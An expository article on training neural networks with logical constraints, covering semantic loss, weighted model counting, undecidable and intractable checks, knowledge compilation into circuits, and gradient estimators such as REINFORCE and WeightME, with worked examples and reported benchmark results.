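# Training neural networks on logical constraints that cannot be decided during training, and learned surrogates for the exact check

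## What it means that a constraint cannot be decided during training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the outputs suit some purpose, usually defined by examples such as labelled photographs. Sometimes the network's builders also know a rule that every acceptable output must obey. For example, a timetable may not put one teacher in two rooms at once, and a program that a network writes should eventually stop. Such a rule, stated in logic, is called a constraint. Research on training networks with constraints is mostly called neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

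Training a neural network on a logical constraint requires a satisfaction signal at each step, a number that measures how far the current output meets the constraint. A computer can calculate this number exactly and almost instantly for some constraints, but not for others, where training has to use a surrogate, a function that stands in for the exact check. A learned surrogate is a model trained on examples that an exact or trusted check has labelled.

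### From a rule to a loss

Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, define the problem by a description of the network's inputs and outputs, a finite set of examples, and a finite set of logical formulas that limit which outputs make sense for a given input. Their example is an image classifier with a separate output for each kind of animal. Every shark is a fish and no shark is a trout, but the classifier's architecture allows it to give "shark" a probability of 0.8 and "fish" a probability of 0.3.

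The usual remedy works through the loss, the single number that training makes small. The survey *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes extra loss terms as a fairly standard way to bring in outside knowledge, and distinguishes terms for constraints on the inputs, on the outputs and on the learned function as a whole. In the simplest case there is one such term:

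total loss = data term + w × constraint term

The data term measures the distance between outputs and labels, the constraint term measures the violation of the rule, and the weight w sets their relative importance. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses this form, as does *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025). In the 2025 paper, the weight balances task accuracy against logical coherence, and the data term can also be removed so that the network learns from the constraint alone. This is possible because a constraint term needs no labels. If the network scores a photograph 0.8 for shark and 0.3 for fish, those scores violate the rule whatever the photograph shows.

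Training then uses gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer calculates a derivative, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. The constraint term must therefore be quick enough to compute at every step and must have a slope.

A sum of two terms also permits trade-offs. If w is small and the labels are noisy, the network with the lowest total loss may break the rule on some inputs, even when the satisfaction signal is perfect. *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research seminar, describes this as an important open problem, because the trained network minimises a mixture of data and constraints, with no guarantee that it satisfies the constraints. *Challenges, Opportunities, and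 Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it.

### A worked example

*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) uses the formula (a or b) and (not b or c) as an example. The network outputs a probability of 0.5 that a is true, 0.1 that b is true and 0.25 that c is true.

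The obvious check rounds the outputs, counting anything above one half as true, and evaluates the formula. If b and c stay fixed while the output for a runs from 0 to 1, both b and c round to false, so the formula holds exactly when a rounds to true. The check returns "no" up to one half and "yes" beyond it. Its graph is a step, with slope zero on either side and no slope at the jump. The derivative is zero at 0.3 and still zero at 0.49, so gradient descent does not move a in either direction. Xu and colleagues make the same point about SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. They note that putting one into a training pipeline destroys the differentiability that training depends on.

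We can restore the slope by treating the three outputs as the probabilities of independent events and computing the probability that the formula is true. Four of the eight assignments of true and false to a, b and c satisfy the formula.

| a | b | c | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375 |
| true | false | true | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 |
| true | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
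| false | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |

The sum, 0.475, is the weighted model count (WMC) of the formula. ("Model" here is the logician's word for a satisfying assignment.) In general, for a formula φ,

WMC(φ) = Σ over assignments I that satisfy φ of Π over literals l in I of w(l)

where a literal is a variable or its negation and w(l) is its probability. Semantic loss, the constraint term of Xu and colleagues, is the negative logarithm of this count.

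To find the derivative with respect to the probability of a, split the count according to whether a is true:

WMC(φ) = w(a) × WMC(φ given a) + (1 − w(a)) × WMC(φ given not a)

Neither of the two smaller counts depends on w(a), so the derivative is their difference. If a is true, the first clause holds, and the second fails only when b is true and c is false, which has probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the count is 1 − 0.075 = 0.925. If a is false, the first clause requires b to be true, and the second then requires c to be true, so the count is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The derivative is 0.925 − 0.025 = 0.9.

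The weighted model count rises linearly with the probability of a, from 0.025 when a is certainly false to 0.925 when it is certainly true, whereas the rounded check jumped. The same rule gives derivatives of −0.25 for b and 0.1 for c. A gradient step that increases the count therefore raises a most, lowers b and raises c slightly. The derivative for b is negative because a true b helps with the first clause, which a can satisfy anyway, and makes the second clause depend on c, which is unlikely. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the count to 0.565.

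### Three obstacles

With three variables, all of this fits in a table. When that is no longer possible, papers tend to explain why with a word such as "intractable", "non-differentiable" or, more loosely, "undecidable". These are different obstacles, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A decision procedure is an algorithm that always stops and returns the correct answer for every question in a given class. A class is undecidable when no such algorithm exists, on any hardware. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) discusses it alongside Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and it is non-trivial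 if some programs have it and others don't. Memory safety and the equivalence of two programs are examples. Almost any interesting constraint on the behaviour of code written by a network therefore raises questions from an undecidable class.

Constraints on real numbers, like those on programs, can be undecidable. Alfred Tarski proved that statements about the real numbers are decidable if they use only arithmetic and comparison. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) recall in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that adding the sine function makes even statements of the form "there are numbers such that ..." undecidable. Constraints on angles or oscillations can easily involve the sine function.

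The constraint may also concern the network itself. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it. They ask whether a given encoder accepts any sequence at all. Many specifications reduce to that question. For example, verifying that an encoder accepts only sequences in which a value follows every key means checking whether it accepts any sequence in which a key lacks its value. They prove the satisfiability question undecidable for a class of encoders that theorists commonly study, even when numerical precision may grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

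In each case the question ranges over an infinite set, such as all running times, all real numbers or all input sequences. Questions about a propositional formula over finitely many true-or-false outputs are always decidable, because an algorithm can try every assignment.

Trying every assignment is intractable beyond small sizes. Three Boolean variables have 8 assignments, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and even the best known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Weighted model counting is harder still because it must add up the weights of all satisfying assignments, while satisfiability requires finding only one. Training has to repeat the computation at every step.

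Worst cases are not typical, though. Marra and colleagues point to solvers that reason over millions of variables, and warn against the blanket claim that symbolic methods cannot scale. Stopping early accounts for much of the saving in computation. In the worked example, once a is true and b is false, the formula holds whatever c is, so two rows of the table combine into one with probability 0.45. *DPNL* (2026) builds an algorithm on this idea. Given a partial assignment, a logic oracle returns 1, 0 or "undetermined", and only the undetermined cases need further splitting. The oracle relies on a decision procedure for the underlying logic, so the method reduces computation but does not address undecidability.

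What looks like a single problem can be undecidable in one version and merely intractable in another. Sälzer and colleagues show that their question becomes decidable once the encoder computes in fixed-width arithmetic, with a set number of bits for each value. It remains NEXPTIME-hard, however, which in practice puts a complete and automatic method out of reach. Gao and colleagues obtain a similar shift by confining every variable to a bounded range and allowing a small tolerance δ. Their algorithm returns either that the statement is true or that a version stricter by δ is false, and where both hold it may return either. For "there are numbers such that ..." statements with sines and exponentials, the relaxed problem is NP-complete, no harder than ordinary satisfiability.

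Real networks run in fixed-width arithmetic, so an undecidability theorem about networks with unbounded precision applies only to an idealisation. For a network on an actual chip, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check the constraint.

**A check without a gradient.** Sometimes a program can check the constraint with a tolerable amount of computation, but the program is a black box, such as a physics simulator, a combinatorial solver, or a compiler with a test suite. As in the worked example, the check is a step function, so it provides no useful gradient. A test suite also covers only some inputs, so it can pass a program that fails on others.

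A missing gradient is in principle the easiest of the three obstacles to get around. Maene and colleagues describe the standard estimator, which draws assignments at random from the network's own probabilities, runs the check on each, and pushes the network towards those that passed:

∇WMC(φ) = average over sampled I of [1 if I satisfies φ, else 0] × ∇ log P(I)

The check returns only yes or no, and the estimate equals the true gradient on average. The estimate fails when draws rarely pass the check. If a formula on 30 variables has a single satisfying assignment and every output is one half, about one draw in a billion passes, and the rest contribute zero. Other methods call a solver again on slightly altered inputs and build a substitute gradient from the differences. Marra and colleagues therefore call it a misconception in the field that the symbolic component must be differentiable.

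Most published work on learned surrogates addresses slow computation and missing gradients, and very little addresses undecidability. The two methods that Maene and colleagues mark as learned in their classification of approximation methods, A-NeSI and Neural#DNF, both approximate weighted model counting, which is decidable. Marra and colleagues also list A-NeSI among methods for reducing computation. Every formula in a counting problem has a correct label that can be computed with enough time and memory, whereas no procedure can supply all the labels for an undecidable class, even with unlimited resources. The good results of learned counters are therefore evidence about undecidable constraints only by analogy.

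### Settled cases in an undecidable class

Undecidability is a property of classes of questions. Any one program either halts or does not, and people can often prove which. Turing's halting theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not determine how many cases a collection of partial methods can settle.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, applied such a collection to Turing machines, minimal idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. They considered machines with five internal states and two symbols, and sought to determine whether each halts when started on a blank tape. They settled all 181,385,789 machines that remained after removing redundant ones, in a proof checked by the proof assistant Coq. The collection consisted of deciders, programs that each handle a large family of machines.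 Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, describe earlier deciders from the same project, each of which specialises in one kind of endless behaviour and returns HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. The deciders in the final proof failed on thirteen machines, which required individual arguments. One of these machines enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so running it step by step could not have revealed the pattern.

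Success at five states does not extend to machines of every size. Some six-state machines already seem to encode hard open problems. One 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, and if those axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that it runs forever.

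Ordinary software is closer to what a network would produce. Sultan and colleagues used 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of a software verification competition, each with a known verdict on whether it terminates for all inputs. GPT-5, a language model from that year, had an F1 score of 0.98 for terminating programs and 0.97 for non-terminating ones. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When GPT-5 could abstain, its competition score was second only to that of PROTON, the winning verification tool. These figures probably overstate how well termination can be judged in general, because the benchmark leaves out every program whose verdict nobody knows. Processing time is a separate problem, since the competition allowed each tool up to 15 minutes of processor time per program, and a training step may involve hundreds of programs.

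A checker that always stops and returns only yes or no must be wrong somewhere on an undecidable class. A false positive accepts an output that violates the constraint, and a false negative rejects an output that satisfies it. If the constraint is "this program terminates", passing a program that loops forever is a false positive. (Sultan and colleagues use the terms the other way round because they count non-termination as the positive class.) The competition deducts 32 points for passing a looping program and 16 for rejecting a terminating one. In training, a false negative withholds credit from a good output, while a false positive gives credit to a bad one and so trains the model to produce more like it.

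The competition does not penalize the answer "unknown", and using it can raise a score considerably. Sultan and colleagues drew ten verdicts from a model for each program and recorded "unknown" unless all the verdicts other than abstentions agreed. This raised the score of the open model Qwen3-32B from 225 to 2,895. A loss function has no such option by default. It must assign a number to every output, so whoever designs the training has to decide what number an "unknown" should become.

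### Checking a proof and finding one

Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but if the program never halts, the run never ends and gives no answer. The halting problem is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm confirms every yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no.

Proofs have the same structure. A program can check whether each step of a complete formal proof is valid, so checking a proof is decidable. But in the formal systems mathematicians normally use, whether a statement has a proof is only semi-decidable. An algorithm can check all possible texts in order of length, and it will find a proof if there is one and otherwise run forever.

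The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, illustrates how much longer it can take to find a proof than to check one. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues note that it too can be stated as a halting question, for a machine with 744 states that halts exactly if the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was open for 167 years until the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with the AI model Claude, in some 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), reported that one independent checking program needed 27 minutes and 42 seconds for the whole proof and another needed 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The 744-state machine therefore never halts, but settling this case does not make the halting problem decidable.

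A correct verdict is also easier to produce than one that a machine can confirm. For each program that a model judged non-terminating, Sultan and colleagues asked for a witness, a description of an endless path through the program that a validator could check, typically in under a second. The validator accepted a witness for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts of non-termination. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so most of the failures lay in the content of the witnesses. A training method that counts only confirmed answers would have discarded more than half of these correct verdicts, while a method with weaker checks could have kept them.

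### Four views

Researchers have responded to these obstacles in four main ways. Some hold that training should use the true probability of satisfaction, or an estimate with known error, because a signal that depends on how the formula is written no longer reflects what the formula means. Those who work with differentiable logic, which translates "and", "or" and "not" into smooth arithmetic, hold that a score available for every formula, with computation proportional to the formula's length, is more useful than an exact value that takes too much computation to obtain. Advocates of learned surrogates hold that a network can imitate a slow or black-box check closely enough to guide training, provided that someone measures how well it does so on the task in question. The last group relies on exact checkers and agrees with *Position* (2026) that unconstrained networks satisfy constraints "often,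 not always", and that a guarantee has to come from the design of the system or from explicit verification. One example is verifying a certificate, an object supplied by the network that, if valid, implies that the property holds.

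## The view that the training signal must be faithful to the formula

In logic, the meaning of a formula is the set of assignments that satisfy it. Two formulas with the same satisfying assignments express the same rule, even if they are written differently, and advocates of a faithful signal hold that training should treat them alike. The weighted model count does so because it depends only on the satisfying assignments, and semantic loss does too because it is computed from that count.

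Scores that take less computation often lack this property. One common shortcut computes the probability of each clause separately and multiplies the results, as if the clauses were independent. In the earlier formula, (a or b) and (not b or c), with a, b and c at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25, the clauses have probabilities 0.55 and 0.925. Their product is 0.509, while the true value is 0.475. The two differ because both clauses contain b. Writing the first clause twice lowers the product to 0.28 without changing the rule.

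The error can be enormous on larger formulas. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) calculates it for 4 × 4 Sudoku, which has 288 valid boards. The shortcut estimates about 433 boards if each cell is one variable with four possible values, but 7 × 10⁻²² if each cell is four true-or-false variables, as most compilers require.

Like the exact count, the product reaches 1 only when the formula is certain to hold, so the dispute over this shortcut is about the path training takes to that maximum. Gradient descent follows the slope of the score, and a score that is wrong by many orders of magnitude may also slope in the wrong direction. Whether this happens often enough to matter is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the formula.

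### Compiling a formula into a circuit

A sum over all assignments has 2ⁿ possible terms for n variables. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) avoids this sum by knowledge compilation, which translates the formula into a logical circuit whose probability is easy to compute. The circuit is a graph with variables and their negations at the bottom and AND and OR gates above them.

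For the worked example, split on b. If b is true, c must be true and a is free. If b is false, a must be true and c is free. The formula is therefore equivalent to

(b and c) or (not b and a)

Now put the probabilities at the bottom of the circuit, multiply at each AND gate and add at each OR gate:

0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.475

This is the weighted model count, computed without a table of assignments. The same arithmetic would give the wrong result on the original formula, because adding 0.5 and 0.1 for "a or b" would double-count the case where both are true. Multiplying is correct when the inputs of an AND gate share no variables, and a circuit is decomposable if this holds for every AND gate. Adding is correct when at most one input of an OR gate can be true at a time, and a circuit is deterministic if this holds for every OR gate. Here the two branches cannot both be true, because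 one requires b and the other requires its negation.

A circuit should also be smooth, meaning that all inputs of an OR gate contain the same variables. The circuit above is not smooth, since one branch leaves out a and the other leaves out c. Adding "a or not a" to the first and "c or not c" to the second makes it smooth. These additions don't change the count, because each has probability 1, but they make it simpler to use the same circuit for other calculations, such as how the probability is distributed over the satisfying assignments.

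One pass up the circuit gives the count, and one pass down gives all the derivatives. In the example, the slope for a is 0.9, the slope for b is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the slope for c is 0.1, which matches the direct calculation. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit. Compilation happens once for each formula, before training, and thousands of training steps can then reuse the circuit.

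The difficulty remains, because in the worst case the circuit is exponentially larger than the formula. Ahmed and colleagues rely on the observation that constraints in practice tend to repeat the same subproblem many times, and a circuit needs to represent it only once.

### What the exact signal achieves

Ahmed and colleagues tested semantic loss on three tasks in which the parts of each output must fit together. In the first, a network received a 4 × 4 grid with a third of its connections missing and had to mark the shortest path between two points. In the second, it received a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict how that person would rank four others. In the third, it received an image of a 12 × 12 map from the video game Warcraft II and had to mark the easiest route across it. All the training examples had labels, so the constraint added only the rule that the output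 must be a path or a ranking.

| Task | Measure | Network alone | With semantic loss | With semantic loss and entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | Valid outputs | 7.0% | 69.9% | 91.6% |
| Grid paths | Fully correct outputs | 5.6% | 28.5% | 30.1% |
| Sushi rankings | Valid outputs | 2.7% | 69.8% | 96.0% |
| Sushi rankings | Fully correct outputs | 1.0% | 15.0% | 18.2% |
| Warcraft routes | Valid outputs | 56.9% | 67.4% | 69.8% |
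| Warcraft routes | Fully correct outputs | 44.8% | 50.9% | 55.0% |

The entropy term in the last column is needed because the count in semantic loss measures how much probability lies on valid outputs, but not how that probability is spread. Suppose that exactly one of three outputs must be true and the network gives each a probability of one third. The rule then holds with probability 0.44, yet all three outputs round to false, which breaks the rule. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also penalise the entropy, or spread, of the distribution over valid outputs, which they compute with a further pass through the circuit. Penalising the entropy over all outputs, valid or not, helped less, bringing the grid network to 75.2%.

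The gain is in how well the parts of each output fit together. On the grids, the network labelled slightly fewer individual connections correctly, 83.0% compared with 85.9% before. An exact signal does not guarantee valid outputs, since three in ten Warcraft routes remained invalid.

These tasks compare semantic loss with no constraint at all, which is weak evidence on whether exactness matters. A fourth task, extracting entities and their relations from text with very few labels, is a better test because Ahmed and colleagues also trained a network with the product shortcut. Semantic loss scored higher in 12 of the 14 combinations of dataset and label count. With 15 labels per relation on one dataset, its F1 score was 27.35, against 21.80 for the shortcut, but many of the other gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. These results modestly support exactness, on constraints simple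 enough for the shortcut to work fairly well.

### Why the exact gradient is hard

Maene and colleagues show why not every useful formula can have a small circuit. The derivative of the count with respect to one variable is the difference between two smaller counts, so a fast method for counting would give a fast method for derivatives. The converse also holds, because the derivative of the count of "φ and t" with respect to a new variable t is exactly the count of φ. Counting and differentiating are therefore equally hard. Both are #P-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems of counting solutions, whereas ordinary satisfiability requires finding only one.

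Gradient descent can live with approximate gradients, so Maene and colleagues next consider estimates with a guarantee. An estimate ŷ of a true value y is an (ε, δ)-approximation if

P(|(y − ŷ) / y| > ε) ≤ δ

The estimate's relative error exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Producing such an estimate is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it for all formulas unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

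The choice of relative error matters because a useless gradient estimator can score well on the more common measure, variance, which here means the average squared distance from the true derivative. For example, an estimator that always returns zero has almost no variance when the true derivative is a billionth.

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, behaves this way. It is the sampling method of the previous section, and its formula comes from rewriting the gradient of the count, which is the sum of ∇P(I) over satisfying assignments I. Since ∇P(I) = P(I) × ∇ log P(I), that sum equals the average of ∇ log P(I) over random draws from the network, with violating draws counted as zero.

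In the earlier example of 30 variables and a single satisfying assignment, a batch of 10,000 draws contains that assignment with a probability of about 1 in 107,000. In all other batches the network receives no signal from the constraint. A guaranteed estimate needs a number of draws on the order of

(1/ε²) × log(2/δ) / WMC(φ)

For a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence, this comes to roughly 4 × 10¹¹ draws. A refinement called IndeCateR makes separate draws with each variable fixed to true and to false. This lowers the variance, but IndeCateR also returns zero nearly always when the formula has few satisfying assignments.

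If satisfying assignments are common, sampling works well. *DPNL* reports results on a leaf-classification task with at most 120 combinations of features. A network trained with REINFORCE reached an accuracy of 0.796, compared with 0.808 for exact inference, and took about seven minutes instead of ten.

Sampling also improves as the network learns. Maene and colleagues trained a digit classifier to add pairs of four-digit numbers, given as images of handwritten digits, with labels only for the sums. At each step they compared the sampled gradient with the exact one. At first the two were almost unrelated. After about 700 steps the sampled gradient became a faithful approximation, because the network's predictions had become confident and most of its draws were close to a satisfying assignment. Since exact gradients had trained the network up to that point, the experiment shows that sampling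 could take over later, but doesn't show that sampling alone could have trained the network that far.

For large formulas, the network may never reach the favourable region. Maene and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of variables the network can have wrong and still be in this region stays roughly constant as the formula grows. If a formula has 1,000 variables and one satisfying assignment, and the network already has 900 variables right, it gives the correct value of each of the other 100 a probability of at most one half. Its chance of drawing the satisfying assignment is then at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Labels for some of the variables therefore do not remove the problem.

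### Drawing only from the satisfying assignments

Maene and colleagues propose a different estimator, WeightME, which never wastes a draw. It samples assignments M that satisfy the formula, each with probability P(M)/WMC(φ), and uses the identity

∂ log WMC(φ) / ∂w(x) = E[1(x true in M) / w(x) − 1(x false in M) / (1 − w(x))]

In the worked example, the satisfying assignments in which a is true account for 0.4625 of the total 0.475, so a is true in 97.4% of the draws, although the network gives it a probability of 0.5. The formula then gives 0.974/0.5 − 0.026/0.5 = 1.89, which is the exact derivative, 0.9/0.475. In effect, the estimator compares how often a variable is true among satisfying assignments with how often the network makes it true, and moves the network towards the first frequency.

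The number of draws needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the size of the formula, as long as these two frequencies differ by at least some fixed amount. Drawing the samples is now the hard part. Known methods can produce approximate samples with guarantees, and the number of SAT solver calls they need grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. Each call solves an instance of an NP-complete problem, so these methods depend on the observation that SAT solvers usually do far better than their worst case.

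The theorem's guarantee does not cover the experiments. For speed, Maene and colleagues ran WeightME with CMSGen, a sampler that passes statistical tests of its output but has no proven error bound. Their results therefore show how well WeightME can work in practice with good samples.

### How well the approximations do

To compare methods of approximating the gradient, Maene and colleagues collected 274 formulas from three years of an annual model counting competition and 100 more from ROAD-R, a set of rules about road scenes for self-driving cars. They set all probabilities near one half, as in an untrained network, and computed the exact gradient with the d4 compiler. They measured the cosine similarity between each approximate gradient and the exact one. This similarity is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

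| Method | Competition 2021 | Competition 2022 | Competition 2023 | ROAD-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 samples | 0.784 | 0.721 | 0.821 | 0.955 |
| Product of clause probabilities | 0.643 | 0.592 | 0.537 | 0.918 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 0.584 | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.897 |
| Straight-through | 0.195 | 0.167 | 0.309 | 0.537 |
| Score function, 10,000 samples | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

Gumbel-Softmax and the straight-through estimator replace the yes-or-no draws with smooth stand-ins, so they provide a gradient even when no draw satisfies the formula. The score-function estimator is the only one in the table besides WeightME that is correct on average, but it did worst by far. The crude product did much better than its errors on Sudoku would suggest, and on the road rules it was almost as good as WeightME.

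Following a gradient that points in roughly the right direction may still not make a formula likely to be true. In a second test, Maene and colleagues used the fast methods to try to raise the probability of 33 easier formulas, each with fewer than 1,000 variables and well within reach of exact solvers. No method succeeded consistently within 10,000 steps. Setting 90% of the variables correctly at the start improved the results, but still no method succeeded on every formula.

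This is the best evidence that exactness matters, but it has limits. Competition formulas are meant to be hard, and a typical training constraint may be more like the road rules. The comparison also includes only formulas that exact solvers can handle, so it leaves out those that require approximation. Finally, the approximate methods had five minutes per gradient, while d4 had no time limit. Even so, none of the approximate methods that rely on solvers finished every formula, which suggests that giving up exactness does not always make the computation faster.

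### Bounds from both sides

When compilation takes too long, one option is to stop it early and use the finished part of the circuit. That part covers some of the satisfying assignments, so its count is a lower bound on the true count. Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen (2025) show in *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits* that using this bound can mislead training even when it is very close to the true count.

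Their example is the formula (not x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃), where x₁, x₂ and x₃ have probabilities 0.99, 0.5 and 0.65. They stop the search with only one branch left, where x₁ and x₂ are both false. They build a second circuit from the assignments found so far that violate the formula, and its count is an upper bound.

| Circuit | Probability of the formula | Slope for x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.6485 | +0.15 |
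| Exact | 0.65175 | −0.175 |
| Upper bound | 0.6535 | −0.35 |
| Mean of the two bounds | 0.651 | −0.10 |

The lower bound is within half a percent of the true probability, but its slope has the wrong sign, so gradient descent would move x₁ the wrong way. The mean of the lower and upper bounds' slopes has the right sign. Dierckx and colleagues prove a limit on how far this mean can be from the true slope, which depends on the gap between the two bounds and the difference between their slopes, both known during training.

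In this example, though, the limit is 0.25, which is larger than the true slope. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the sign, and the mean is correct here partly by luck. In AIhub's plain-language account, *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), the researchers list loose bounds and imperfectly aligned gradients among the method's limitations.

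Their experimental results are mixed as well. They learned the parameters of three Bayesian networks, which are probability models rather than neural networks, and measured the average error on queries kept out of training. With 50 seconds of compilation per query, the pair of circuits had an error of 0.003 on the network called pigs, against 0.020 for the lower bound alone. On munin, the lower bound alone did better, with an error of 0.036 against 0.066 for the pair. The runs with two circuits on munin all ended at about an hour, which looks like a time limit, so they may have had fewer training steps.

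Training with exact circuits did worse than training with the 50-second approximations on all three networks, because exact training had to drop every query that the compiler could not finish in ten minutes. A rough signal that covers the whole problem can therefore be more useful than an exact one that covers only the easy part.

*DPNL* obtains similar bounds without compiling a circuit. Its search adds the probability of regions that certainly satisfy the constraint to a lower bound, and subtracts the probability of regions that certainly violate it from an upper bound, which starts at 1. The gap between the bounds equals the probability still unresolved. Once the gap is at most 2ε, the search can stop, because the midpoint is within ε of the true probability.

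The bounds are valid whenever the search stops, but they are useful for training only if it has run long enough. In one test, a network had to learn to tell whether a 4 × 4 grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku. With 0.05 seconds of search per grid, accuracy was 0.499, no better than guessing. It rose to 0.815 with 0.07 seconds and 0.880 with 0.08 seconds, after which more time made little difference.

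### The objection of scale

The usual objection to requiring a faithful training signal is that it works only on toy problems, and the *DPNL* experiments partly support this. In those experiments, DeepProbLog, an early system that compiles the complete formula for each example, could train on the addition of two-digit numbers but ran out of time at three digits. *DPNL*'s exact search reached four digits, at 6.1 seconds of reasoning per example, and its bounded version cut this to 0.27 seconds with almost the same accuracy. Of the two versions, only the bounded one finished at eight digits, with an average accuracy of 0.72 that varied widely between runs. A-NeSI, which trains a network to imitate the count, came close to that average and was more than fifty times faster.

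Part of the answer is to use machine-checked proofs to rule out compiler bugs, a less obvious source of unfaithfulness. *XLOG* (2026) describes an engine that performs exact counting on graphics processors and certifies, with such a proof, that the finished circuit is equivalent to the original formula. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) does something comparable for a standard language for describing categories and their relations. Its proofs show that certain simplifications either preserve the count or shift the loss by a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. Machine-checked proofs don't help with formulas whose circuits are too large.

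According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, no existing compiler can produce a circuit even for the rules of a 9 × 9 Sudoku. The paper divides compilation into three stages to find where an approximation does the least harm: representing each small constraint (such as "these two cells differ"), multiplying these representations together, and treating whatever remains separate as independent. Most fast methods introduce all of their error in the last stage, where there is no bound on it.

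The study's own method, APRICOT, approximates in the earlier stages. It represents a constraint as a tensor train, a chain of small matrices that replaces a huge table with one entry per assignment. Multiplying the matrices that correspond to each variable's value gives the entry for that assignment. When two constraints are combined exactly, the dimensions of their matrices multiply, so the chain becomes too large after many combinations. APRICOT therefore compresses the chain after each combination by dropping the parts that contribute least.

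If the compressed table differs from the true one by at most ε (measured as the square root of the summed squared differences), the estimated probability is off by at most ε. This bounds only the absolute error, so Maene and colleagues' warning about small quantities applies here too. Under uniform probabilities, a random filling of a 9 × 9 board is valid with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶, so the bound is of little use at the start of training unless ε is extremely small.

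The estimates were often much better than the shortcut's, by orders of magnitude on counting, arithmetic and scene-description problems. But an accurate count does not guarantee that a representation is faithful to the formula. In the Sudoku experiments, some heavily compressed representations gave nearly the right number of valid boards but could not tell valid boards from invalid ones when the researchers tested 1,000 of each.

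How much a faithful training signal helps learning depends on the constraint. On visual Sudoku, and on a task that asks whether all objects in a scene differ, networks trained with the independence shortcut recognised individual digits and objects with close to 99% accuracy, which left little room for a better count to help. On addition, multiplication and counting distinct objects, the faithful methods did far better, and nearly half of the arithmetic runs with the shortcut failed to converge.

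The study's hypothesized explanation is hidden intermediate quantities, such as the carry in addition. In 17 + 25, the units column sums to 12, which leaves a 2 and a carry of 1 that must be added to the tens column. A method that treats the columns as independent allows a carry of 1 out of the units column and a carry of 0 into the tens column, so the label for the sum provides less information about the digits. Sudoku has no such quantities because each of its rules compares two visible cells.

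If this is right, the case for a faithful signal is strong for some constraints and weak for others, and the number of variables is a poor predictor of which. Better counts also do not prevent reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies the formula using the wrong concepts.

### When the outputs depend on one another

So far the network's outputs have been independent events. Language models, however, are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one symbol at a time and each symbol's probability depends on those before it. This adds a second difficulty, unrelated to the formula. Even the probability that a particular symbol appears at a given later position is #P-hard to compute, because it requires a sum over every possible text before that position.

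Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, keep the formula exact and approximate the distribution. They draw one complete output from the model, try every symbol at each position while keeping the rest fixed, and compute the model's probability for each version. For a Sudoku board this means 81 × 9 = 729 versions. Normalising at each position gives the probability of each symbol there, given the rest of the output. They treat these probabilities as independent and feed them into the compiled circuit as before. The resulting loss penalises the probability the model places on violations close to the sampled output.

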